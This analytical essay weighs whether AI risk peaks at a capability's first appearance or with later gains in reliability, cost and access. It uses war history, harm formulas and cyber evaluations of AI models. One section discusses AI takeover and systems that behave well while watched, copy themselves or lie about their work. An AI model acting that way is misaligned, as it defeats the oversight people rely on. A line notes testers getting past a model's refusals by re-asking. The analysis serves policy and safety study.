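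Japan is the most persuasive case because the two theories predict different outcomes there. But a defender of the leading-sector view can reply that the United States invented the microprocessor and dominated software, so it led in the sectors that turned out to matter. Japan also suffered a financial crash and had an ageing population, which had little to do with how fast its companies adopted computers. Three cases are too few to separate these causes. Ding also studies long-run economic growth, and a country could lose a war long before it benefited from better engineering schools.

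In earlier work, Ding gave first movers more credit in some fields. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes technologies, such as aircraft engines, in which early leaders keep their advantage because development is expensive and experience accumulates. China's defence companies, for example, still lagged behind the leading engine makers despite government support. Ding and Dafoe contrast these technologies with others, such as railways and electricity, whose benefits spread across the whole economy. They think electricity was most strategically important from 1890 to 1920, well after the first power stations opened. Whether being first matters therefore depends partly on how easily others can copy the technology.

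### Productivity and catastrophe

Productivity figures average over millions of uses, so they are a poor guide to a technology that could do its worst damage in a single use. Steam spread slowly because a mill owner with a good river had no reason to pay for coal. But someone who wants an outcome that nothing else can provide will put up with a tool that is expensive, unreliable and usable only once. The first atomic bombs cost far more than TNT per ton of explosive power when development is included, but the United States used two within weeks of the first test.

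Some harms resemble ordinary production. Fraudsters repeat the same act thousands of times, so they benefit from a cheaper or more reliable method, much as a mill owner benefited from a better boiler. But a person who wanted to start a pandemic would need to succeed only once, and a crude first version of the method might be enough.

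## Why a first may carry more risk

People who think first-of-kind capabilities are especially dangerous argue that defenders are unprepared for them, only one actor has them, nobody can rehearse for them, and nobody can undo them.

### Unprepared defenders

1. People seldom build defences against a harm before they believe that someone can cause it.
2. Those defences take time to build.

Much of the defence against an AI ability has little to do with the AI model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines societal adaptation as changes that reduce the expected harm from an AI ability without changing the ability or its spread. The paper describes a chain in which someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Society can adapt at each of the last three steps.

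Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's employees into giving away their passwords. The manufacturer can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping its employees' contact details private. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training them and letting very few of them open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a theft by keeping false documents among the real ones, so a foreign buyer can't trust what it gets.

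Changes like these can take years. Bernardi and colleagues mention that pedestrian collisions in Britain rose and later fell, partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns.

3. Someone will misuse the ability before the defences are ready.

This premise is doubtful for AI, because the first to have a new ability is usually a large company that doesn't want to attack anyone. An ability may therefore be safest when it first appears. The policy researcher Helen Toner bases a strategy on this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The best model of the day costs more to train each year, but the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good laptop only a couple of years later.

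Toner calls the time before an ability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. She starts it when someone demonstrates the ability, or earlier if developers can clearly see the ability coming. During that time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, fund antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and help power companies rework their security. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of new models or by forecasting abilities sooner.

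A buffer only helps if someone notices that it has begun. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that developers may overlook a dangerous ability, which is then discovered only after the model is public. Toner worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. That ability would be widely available almost as soon as it first appeared, leaving hardly any buffer.

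People can also fail to act on a warning. Wirtz (2023) recalls in *A Strategist's Guide to Disruptive Innovation* that an engineer at the film company Kodak invented the first digital camera in 1975. Kodak's executives accurately estimated how long digital photography would take to catch on, but ignored it because they thought of Kodak as a chemical company.

4. The period just after a first is therefore the most dangerous.

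This doesn't follow if the ability spreads faster than the defences improve. If the number of equally dangerous holders rises a hundredfold, defences have to prevent 99% of the harm from each to keep the total risk the same. The risk may well be highest at the end of the buffer, when many people have the ability and the defences are still incomplete.

### Monopoly

1. When an ability first becomes achievable, the best-funded developer gets it first and, for a time, has it alone.

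Pilz and colleagues support this premise with a simple model of what money buys in AI training:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing, f_h is the amount of computation that money buys, and f_a is the performance the developer can get from that computation. Both functions rise over time because chips keep getting cheaper for the same computation and training methods become more efficient. As a result, more people can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and any given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). Smaller developers therefore keep reaching abilities that only the leader used to have, while the leader moves on to new ones.

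In 2017, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Two trends roughly account for this drop. Chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed about every nine months. Together these halved the cost every six and a half months, or cut it by a factor of about 160 in four years.

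At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would match the leader's present abilities in 22 months, and one with a hundredth of the budget would need more than three and a half years. These figures come from image classification, so they are only a rough guide to other kinds of AI. They also assume that everyone learns of better methods at the same time. The leader's monopoly will last longer if it keeps its methods secret, and it will have no monopoly if it publishes its model's parameters.

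Some dangerous abilities may not need a large budget. AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3. A tool for designing biological weapons could need similarly little computation, so its first owner might be a small group that no regulator was watching.

2. An actor that alone holds a powerful enough ability can use it to dominate everyone else.

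Such an actor would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two degrees of power that AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its enemies without threatening their nuclear deterrents, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their power supplies and communications. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overcome nuclear deterrence and impose its will on every rival. Hendrycks and colleagues take the second possibility seriously because superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could speed up every kind of weapons research at once.

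Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that no single step necessarily gives such an advantage. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The advantage would then depend on the size of the lead, and they think a large lead would be hard to keep. On a five-level security scale, where the fifth level would keep out the best-resourced states, most people put AI companies at two or three. Rivals could steal the leader's model. If they expected to fall far behind, they could also sabotage or bomb its data centres.

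Some contests reward even a tiny lead. Pilz and colleagues mention automated trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit. War is seldom like that, and the United States did not achieve domination during its four-year atomic monopoly.

A better answer is that the gap could widen very quickly. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI research, which would produce better AI systems, and so on. A lead of one level might grow to fifteen before rivals could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but argue that development at that speed would make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems. If that happened, no person or government would have the advantage. That is a good reason for a state not to race, but it doesn't make the situation safer for everyone else.

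3. Rivals may attack before the leader has such an advantage, because they fear what comes afterwards.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite two cases in which fear of a rival's growing power led people to consider attacking first. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme. They argue that states could use the same fear to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain a strategic monopoly through AI.

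Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence might work for a while. But it depends on every government believing that its rivals really would attack, and better chips and methods will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without large data centres. A government could also bomb a data centre because it wrongly concluded that its rival was training a decisive system there.

4. A first-of-kind capability is therefore dangerous while one actor holds it, and even before anyone does.

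The second half of this conclusion is better supported than the first, since governments can act on a mistaken fear. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about leads, a long run of improvements could also make one actor too powerful, even if no first-of-kind capability marked the point when its lead became decisive.

### No rehearsal

1. At some point, an AI system will be able to take control of the world from people for the first time, if it tries.

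The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this premise in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He ties the first critical try to the first moment when AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. This could mean that one system can take over without help, or that many can do so together, either by coordinating or because they all seek power at about the same time. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly prevent any single system from ever having that much power, and that they should try. He is less hopeful about avoiding the cases with many systems if companies use superhuman AI throughout the economy, so the worry behind the premise remains even though his distinctions weaken it.

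2. The methods that keep AI systems under control must work on that occasion, even though developers have tested them only on weaker systems.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue against building superintelligence. A central part of their case is that people couldn't recover from a failed first attempt. When a bridge falls down, engineers can usually find out why and build better ones, but if an AI system takes over, nobody will be able to apply the lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back to repair.

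If AI improves gradually, however, developers should be able to practice on weaker systems first. A system slightly too weak to take over would resemble the first one strong enough to do so, but its failures would be survivable. Developers might catch it copying itself to another computer or lying about its work, and fix the training method that caused it. The more gradual the improvement, the less the first system able to take over should differ from the last one its developers tested.

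Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the most important difference, whether a takeover attempt could succeed, remains however small the step is. A system that can't take over has a reason to behave well, because an attempt would fail and its developers would retrain it. Once an attempt could succeed, that reason disappears. Good behavior in even a thousand earlier tests might show only that the system predicted an attempt would fail. This is a serious objection to tests of a model's behavior, but a weaker one to methods that examine its internal workings, if developers can make those methods reliable.

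Rehearsals also help only if developers stop when one goes badly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another of Carlsmith's models, from 2025, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay below the highest level that its developer can handle safely. The developer can test how close the AI is to that level, but testing is of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping. Speed also matters, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each system before a stronger one replaces it.

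3. Methods that nobody has tested under real conditions often fail the first time.
4. The first system able to take over is therefore more dangerous than later ones.

The conclusion is plausible for any one system, but it doesn't show that most of the risk lies in the first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first very capable system might be safe enough and a later, more powerful one might fail. Suppose the first has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of the next nine has a 2% chance. The first is five times as dangerous as any of the others, but there is a 15% chance that the first causes no catastrophe and one of the next nine does.

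### Irreversibility

1. Once people know that something is possible, nobody can make them forget it.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they can't un-invent a technology.

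In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi gave the best reason to doubt this. They argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the judgement and skill that people gain by doing the work and can't fully write down. If a generation of designers retired without successors, their countries would have to reinvent much of what they knew. Something similar happened on a small scale in the 2000s, when the United States set out to refurbish one of its warheads, found that it no longer knew how to make one of the materials inside, and took years to relearn.

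An ability can disappear even if everyone remembers that it existed. This is much less likely with AI, because anyone who copies a model's trained parameters gets most of the skill. But then releasing the parameters is the step that can't be undone, and that may happen long after the ability first appears.

2. Proof that something is possible encourages others to try it.

Backers of a project often fear most that it is hopeless, and a demonstration removes that fear. Stalin already had a small atomic project when the United States bombed Hiroshima, and within two weeks he put a special committee in charge of a much larger one. But he also had spies' reports of how the Americans had built the bomb, so his scientists' speed is not a fair measure of the demonstration's effect.

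3. Some abilities would be devastating if many people had them.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have banned glass, metal and batteries, so sooner or later people would have begun destroying cities. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make civilisation extremely likely to be devastated, unless they move far enough away from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police can't reliably prevent crimes, no world authority can solve the worst problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would use such an ability however much it harmed them.

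4. A first-of-kind capability can therefore commit the world to a danger that grows afterwards.

Bostrom's example supports this only in part. Real nuclear weapons were as new in 1945 as his imaginary ones would have been, but making them took a rare metal and a huge industry, so they did not destroy civilisation. The imaginary weapon is so dangerous because it is easy to make, and an improvement that made an old weapon that easy to make would be just as bad. In this argument, the first appearance matters mainly because it starts people working on such improvements.

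### Surprise weapons in war

Military history provides a rough test of the first two arguments, because soldiers have often faced weapons that only their enemy had and that they had no defence against. Michael Handel's 1987 study of such cases, *Technological Surprise in War*, defines technological surprise as the one-sided advantage an army gains from a new weapon, or a new way of using a known one, against an enemy that is unaware of it or has no countermeasure ready. The advantage therefore lasts only until the enemy has a countermeasure.

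This definition covers improvements as well as first-of-kind capabilities, and militaries have suffered badly from both. In April 1862, the Confederate commander of Fort Pulaski in Georgia refused to surrender because he thought the Union's mortars were too far away to hurt him. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) recounts that the Union's new rifled guns forced the fort to surrender after scarcely a day. The guns improved on a weapon that was centuries old. In 1941, the Japanese navy attached wooden fins to its torpedoes so that they would work in the shallow water of Pearl Harbor, and the US Navy had not expected torpedoes to work there. Wirtz thinks the fins had a very large effect on history.

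The military study *On Flexibility* cites a distinction between failing to know about a weapon and misjudging one that everyone knows about. Israel made the second mistake in the 1973 war with Egypt. It knew about the Sagger anti-tank missile but had not expected Egypt to use it as it did.

The first uses of new weapons have often achieved less than improvements to existing ones. In War on the Rocks' *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting*, the retired marine colonel Mark Cancian argues that technological surprise doesn't usually win wars between great powers. Germany's first large-scale use of poison gas, in 1915, gained only local advantages because Germany wasn't ready to exploit them before its enemies found countermeasures. Japan's Zero, by contrast, did the same job as other fighters but did it better, and it gave Japan command of the air for about a year.

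The tank is harder to dismiss because it later became one of the most important weapons on land. Britain first used tanks on 15 September 1916, during the Battle of the Somme. No earlier vehicle could carry guns across trenches and barbed wire under machine-gun fire, so the tank can fairly be called a first-of-kind capability. The Germans had no tanks of their own and no weapon designed to stop one. If a monopoly and unprepared defenders were enough, the first attack should have been the tank's most successful.

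Britain had 49 tanks for the attack, and about a third of them broke down or got stuck before it began. Some of the rest frightened German soldiers and helped capture the village of Flers, but the army advanced less than two miles and didn't break through. Ernest Swinton, one of the officers behind the tank, had warned months earlier against using tanks a few at a time, because their best chance was to surprise the enemy. General Haig used them anyway, and after the attack he asked for a thousand more.

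Tanks achieved much more once they were no longer new. At Cambrai in November 1917, the British attacked with more than 400 and advanced up to five miles in a day, although the Germans soon won back most of the ground. At Amiens in August 1918, an attack combining tanks, infantry, aircraft and artillery advanced up to eight miles on the first day. By then the Germans had armour-piercing bullets, anti-tank rifles and nearly two years' experience of fighting tanks. Britain's larger numbers, better machines and practice more than made up for the loss of surprise. But tanks were still so unreliable that only six were fit to fight four days after the attack at Amiens began.

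The tank also shows a gap in the argument about rehearsal, which is that the first users of a new ability haven't practised with it either. In 1916 the crews had little training, and their commanders didn't know how tanks and infantry should work together. The tank fits the argument from irreversibility somewhat better, since it was no longer a secret after the first attack. But the Germans were slow to imitate it and built only about 20 of their own heavy design during the war.

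Some of the disappointment comes from exaggerated hopes. Tracy (2026), in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, studied four weapons that Russia used for the first time in its war against Ukraine: two hypersonic missiles, a ballistic missile and a glide bomb. Each performed either worse or better than Western observers had expected, and observers came to treat all four as normal weapons. Tracy concludes that analysts should ask how a new weapon would perform in current warfare before speculating that it will transform war.

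These writers all treat nuclear weapons as an exception, or at least a possible one. Cancian says the atomic bombs forced an end to the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet entry into the war contributed. Wirtz quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who doubted nearly every claim for a revolutionary weapon but allowed a "possible striking exception" for nuclear weapons. Tracy says nuclear weapons clearly gained an aura of exceptionalism after their use.

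The atomic bomb was dangerous from its first use because one bomb and one trained crew could destroy a city. A tank, by contrast, was of little use without hundreds of others and an army that knew how to follow it. A new AI ability is likely to be most dangerous at its first use if, like the bomb, it doesn't need to be used in large numbers or with much practice in the field.

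## Why later improvements may carry more risk

Criminals and spies were breaking into computers long before AI models could help them. With an old harm like this, what matters is how much more of it a new AI model causes. A simple expected-harm model multiplies five quantities:

yearly harm = actors with access × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success × share that defences fail to stop

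The chance of success is measured against the defences that exist when the ability first appears, and the last term covers the defences people add later. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the first four terms to estimate the yearly losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula and adds a multiplier for how a developer releases its model. The multiplier is highest for open weights.

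The numbers in this example are invented for illustration:

| Stage | Actors | Attempts each | Chance of success | Share defences miss | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 5 | 2 | 10% | 100% | 1 |
| Better reliability | 5 | 2 | 60% | 100% | 6 |
| Wider access | 500 | 2 | 60% | 100% | 600 |
| Better defences | 500 | 2 | 60% | 5% | 30 |

If each success costs $10 million, the yearly loss rises from $10 million at the first demonstration, the safest of the four stages, to $6 billion. Very good defences then reduce it to $300 million, which is still 30 times the initial loss.

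A larger loss per success doesn't change this order by itself, because it multiplies every row equally. The order would change if a single success were an unrecoverable catastrophe. Ten attempts at 10% each have a 65% chance of at least one success, so most of the danger would come in the first year. The first stage would also be the worst if early victims were so unprepared that each lost more than 600 times as much as a later victim.

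Early defences could also reverse the order, but they would have to be extremely effective. Once 500 actors have access, defences would have to stop more than 599 of every 600 attacks that would otherwise succeed to keep successes below one a year. If only 15 actors ever got access, stopping 95% would be enough.

Murray and colleagues first estimated losses from attacks with little or no use of AI, then estimated how each quantity behind those losses would change if attackers used the best AI of late 2025. Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They rose most in phishing by unskilled criminals, an old crime. No single quantity explained the rise across all the scenarios.

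These results are weak evidence, because human experts estimated only one scenario, and an AI model playing five experts estimated the rest. In the scenario that both estimated, the humans expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### From demonstration to usable tool

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models of February 2026 never finished the attack in ten attempts. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, also from April, finished it in six of ten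 in a later evaluation.

Anterola and colleagues see the real change as the step from no completions to some, and propose a capability threshold there. But under the formula, going from two successes in ten attempts to six adds twice as much harm as going from none to two. Ten attempts are also too few to measure either model's success rate well. The true rate could be from 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5, and from about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview.

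Reliability helps an attacker mainly because a reliable tool needs less expert supervision and gives defenders fewer failed attempts to notice. The savings on computing matter less. AISI puts the cost of a long run on this network at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, a success would cost about $850 on average for a model that succeeds 10% of the time and about $140 for one that succeeds 60% of the time, both far less than a typical ransom. AISI's network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test provides little evidence about how much reliability reduces supervision or detection.

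An attacker who can keep trying may not need a reliable AI agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares how often AI agents succeed at least once in several attempts with how often they succeed every time. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 60% success rate has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of succeeding all five times. Occasional success is enough for a thief working through a list of companies, but a saboteur who wants to shut down five power stations on the same night needs every attempt to succeed.

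The same paper reports that reliability has improved more slowly than capability. Agents tend to choose similar kinds of action each time but carry them out in a different order. This lag gives defenders some time between the demonstration of an attack and a dependable tool for it, at least where failure would expose the attacker. It gives them hardly any time for phishing, because sending another email costs almost nothing.

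### Cheaper models and more users

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The most advanced models, however, became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. A new ability may therefore be too expensive for most criminals at first but become affordable soon afterwards.

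*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it and might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI adds that prices may fall more slowly in future, because very small models may never manage complicated work and cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in practice.

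Open-weight models also increase the number of users. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking abilities of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

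It isn't clear that the gap is still closing. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability earlier in 2026, but in October its *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train their models to pass. Even ten months is short compared with the time many organisations take to replace old computer systems.

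Open models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused to help, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again. A developer also can't ban someone who is running a downloaded copy.

Recent attacks fit this argument well. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The agency says attacks now cost less, largely because of ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that their tools let them do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do.

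Many people who could afford an attack at the lower price would still have no wish to carry one out, and others would have no safe way to collect a ransom. In Murray and colleagues' scenarios, the number of attempts per actor was never the main reason for the rise in risk, partly because attackers still had to avoid the police. The jump from 5 actors to 500 in the example therefore depends as much on an assumption about how many people would attack as on the lower price.

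Cheap AI helps defenders too. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to find flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Clem Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Henry Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI thinks this claim is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

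Papadatos has the stronger argument when repairs are slow to reach users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Finding and repairing a flaw can therefore show attackers where it is while most users are still exposed.

### Small gains that add up

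Because the terms in the formula multiply, small changes can compound quickly. Suppose the number of actors, their attempts, their chance of success and the loss per success each rise by 20% a year, while defences stay the same. Yearly harm would double in the first year and be about 38 times higher after five, though no single change would seem urgent. Looking only at each model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already possible without it, can miss this growth, since 24 releases that each add 10% raise the total almost tenfold.

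Hacking ability has grown in much this way. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of models' time horizons on hacking tasks, which measure task length by how long the work takes humans. The horizon rose from 30 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. This 360-fold increase took between eight and nine doublings.

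Some gains don't need a new model. GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it use ten million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) instead of two million. A regulator who looked only at new releases would have missed that increase.

But people do notice some of these gains. AISI called the advances of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview some of the largest it had seen since it began testing, and in December 2026 the NCSC published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Plotting results over several years also reveals slow growth. Small gains don't hide the danger, but they are a reason to measure abilities regularly rather than wait for an announcement.

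### Do people prepare for what they can foresee?

Those who focus on first-of-kind capabilities can reply that later improvements are less dangerous because people see them coming. Falling prices and rising success rates follow trends, so governments and companies should have time to prepare, though their record of using that time is mixed.

Preparations for the year 2000 are the most famous success. Many old programs stored years as two digits and would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some countries that spent far less also had few problems, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary. But everyone knew the deadline, and most organisations expected to suffer if their own systems failed.

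Encryption is a closer parallel to AI because the danger came from falling costs. In 1977 the American government adopted an encryption standard called DES. That year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could break it in about a day by trying every key, and they expected the price to fall. The government began looking for a replacement in 1997. The following year, a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The replacement became the official standard in 2001, so the forecast led to preparation, but only after two decades.

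Preparation for AI-assisted hacking looks worse so far. In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still blamed vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long". According to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, years of buying "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed. Some organisations surely did prepare, and the attacks they prevented are hard to count, but many had left known problems unfixed for years.

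AI-assisted hacking has no deadline, unlike the year 2000 problem, and much of the loss falls on people other than those who would pay for repairs. For example, a company that neglects its security may let its customers' data be stolen and leave them to deal with the resulting fraud.

People can sometimes foresee first-of-kind capabilities too. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, before anyone had one powerful enough to break the encryption in common use. How well people prepare seems to depend more on who pays and how clear the deadline is than on whether the danger is new.

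### Causes and the best moment to act

Another reply is that the first demonstration causes everything after it. Nobody can make an ability cheaper or more reliable before it exists, so perhaps we should attribute the 600 successes in the example to the first demonstration, as well as its own single success.

Preventing a particular first-of-kind capability may change very little, even though the later harm could not have happened without some first. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, both completed AISI's simulated attack. If either company had never trained its model, the other would still have reached the same milestone at about the same time. The atomic bomb was different, because in 1945 only one country was close to having it.

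The first appearance of a capability isn't necessarily the best time to act, even if it caused everything that followed. In the example, stopping four of the five original actors would prevent less than one success a year. Limiting access to 50 actors instead of 500 would prevent 540 successes a year until the new defences arrive. A government with limited money and staff should compare how much each measure would prevent.

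Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, and developers can make that decision separately from the decision to build the model. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. As of August 2026, however, the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk covered certain closed models but reportedly no open ones, according to The Next Web.

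Work on defences has to start early because it often takes longer than the ability takes to spread. The American government needed more than four years to choose and approve a replacement for the DES encryption standard, and users then had to install it. If an ability reaches open models four to seven months after its first demonstration, work that begins at the demonstration will often finish too late. Slow repairs are best started when forecasts and tests of the component skills show that the ability is coming.

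## What AI has shown so far in hacking and biology

Tests of hacking skill gave some warning of what AI models would soon be able to do. In 2025, OpenAI tested its models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said in December that it would plan as though each new model could reach the second-highest level on its hacking scale. The warning was right, but it came only about two months before OpenAI released the first model it treated this way, in February 2026.

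OpenAI has since retired those challenges. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its models did so well on them that the scores gave little information, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Other hacking tests have also become too easy within a year or so, which makes it hard to track progress from 2025 to the present with a single test. The results in this table come from four different tests and can't be compared directly.

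| Date | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Capture-the-flag challenges | 27% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | The same challenges | 76% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Weakly defended company network | 3 of 10 attempts |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Challenges on real software and devices | 86 of 226 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Well-protected company network | Every completed attempt |

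### From single skills to whole attacks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real break-in can take dozens of steps. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

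Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. That improvement of less than 40% was the difference between never finishing and finishing in three of ten attempts. The ten-step arithmetic produces the same pattern.

The institute also measures time horizons on hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for the best models' horizons fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Those rates are equivalent to growth of about 2.8 and 5.9 times a year. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. METR's data on general software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

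Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth, partly because its tests had become too easy. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Once a model solves the hardest tasks on a test, the test can't measure how far above the trend the model is.

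### How large a jump was Mythos Preview?

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good at hacking because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

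Seven months is a small jump by the standard of AI Impacts, whose survey counted only jumps of ten years or more. But AI hacking has been improving so quickly that a lot changes in seven months. If the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it nearly triples in seven.

The index mostly measures exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded in the software of 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so much of the increase may have come from people searching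 harder.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems better than earlier tools. Curl is only one program and is unusually well checked, so the result may not apply to neglected software, which has more flaws left to find.

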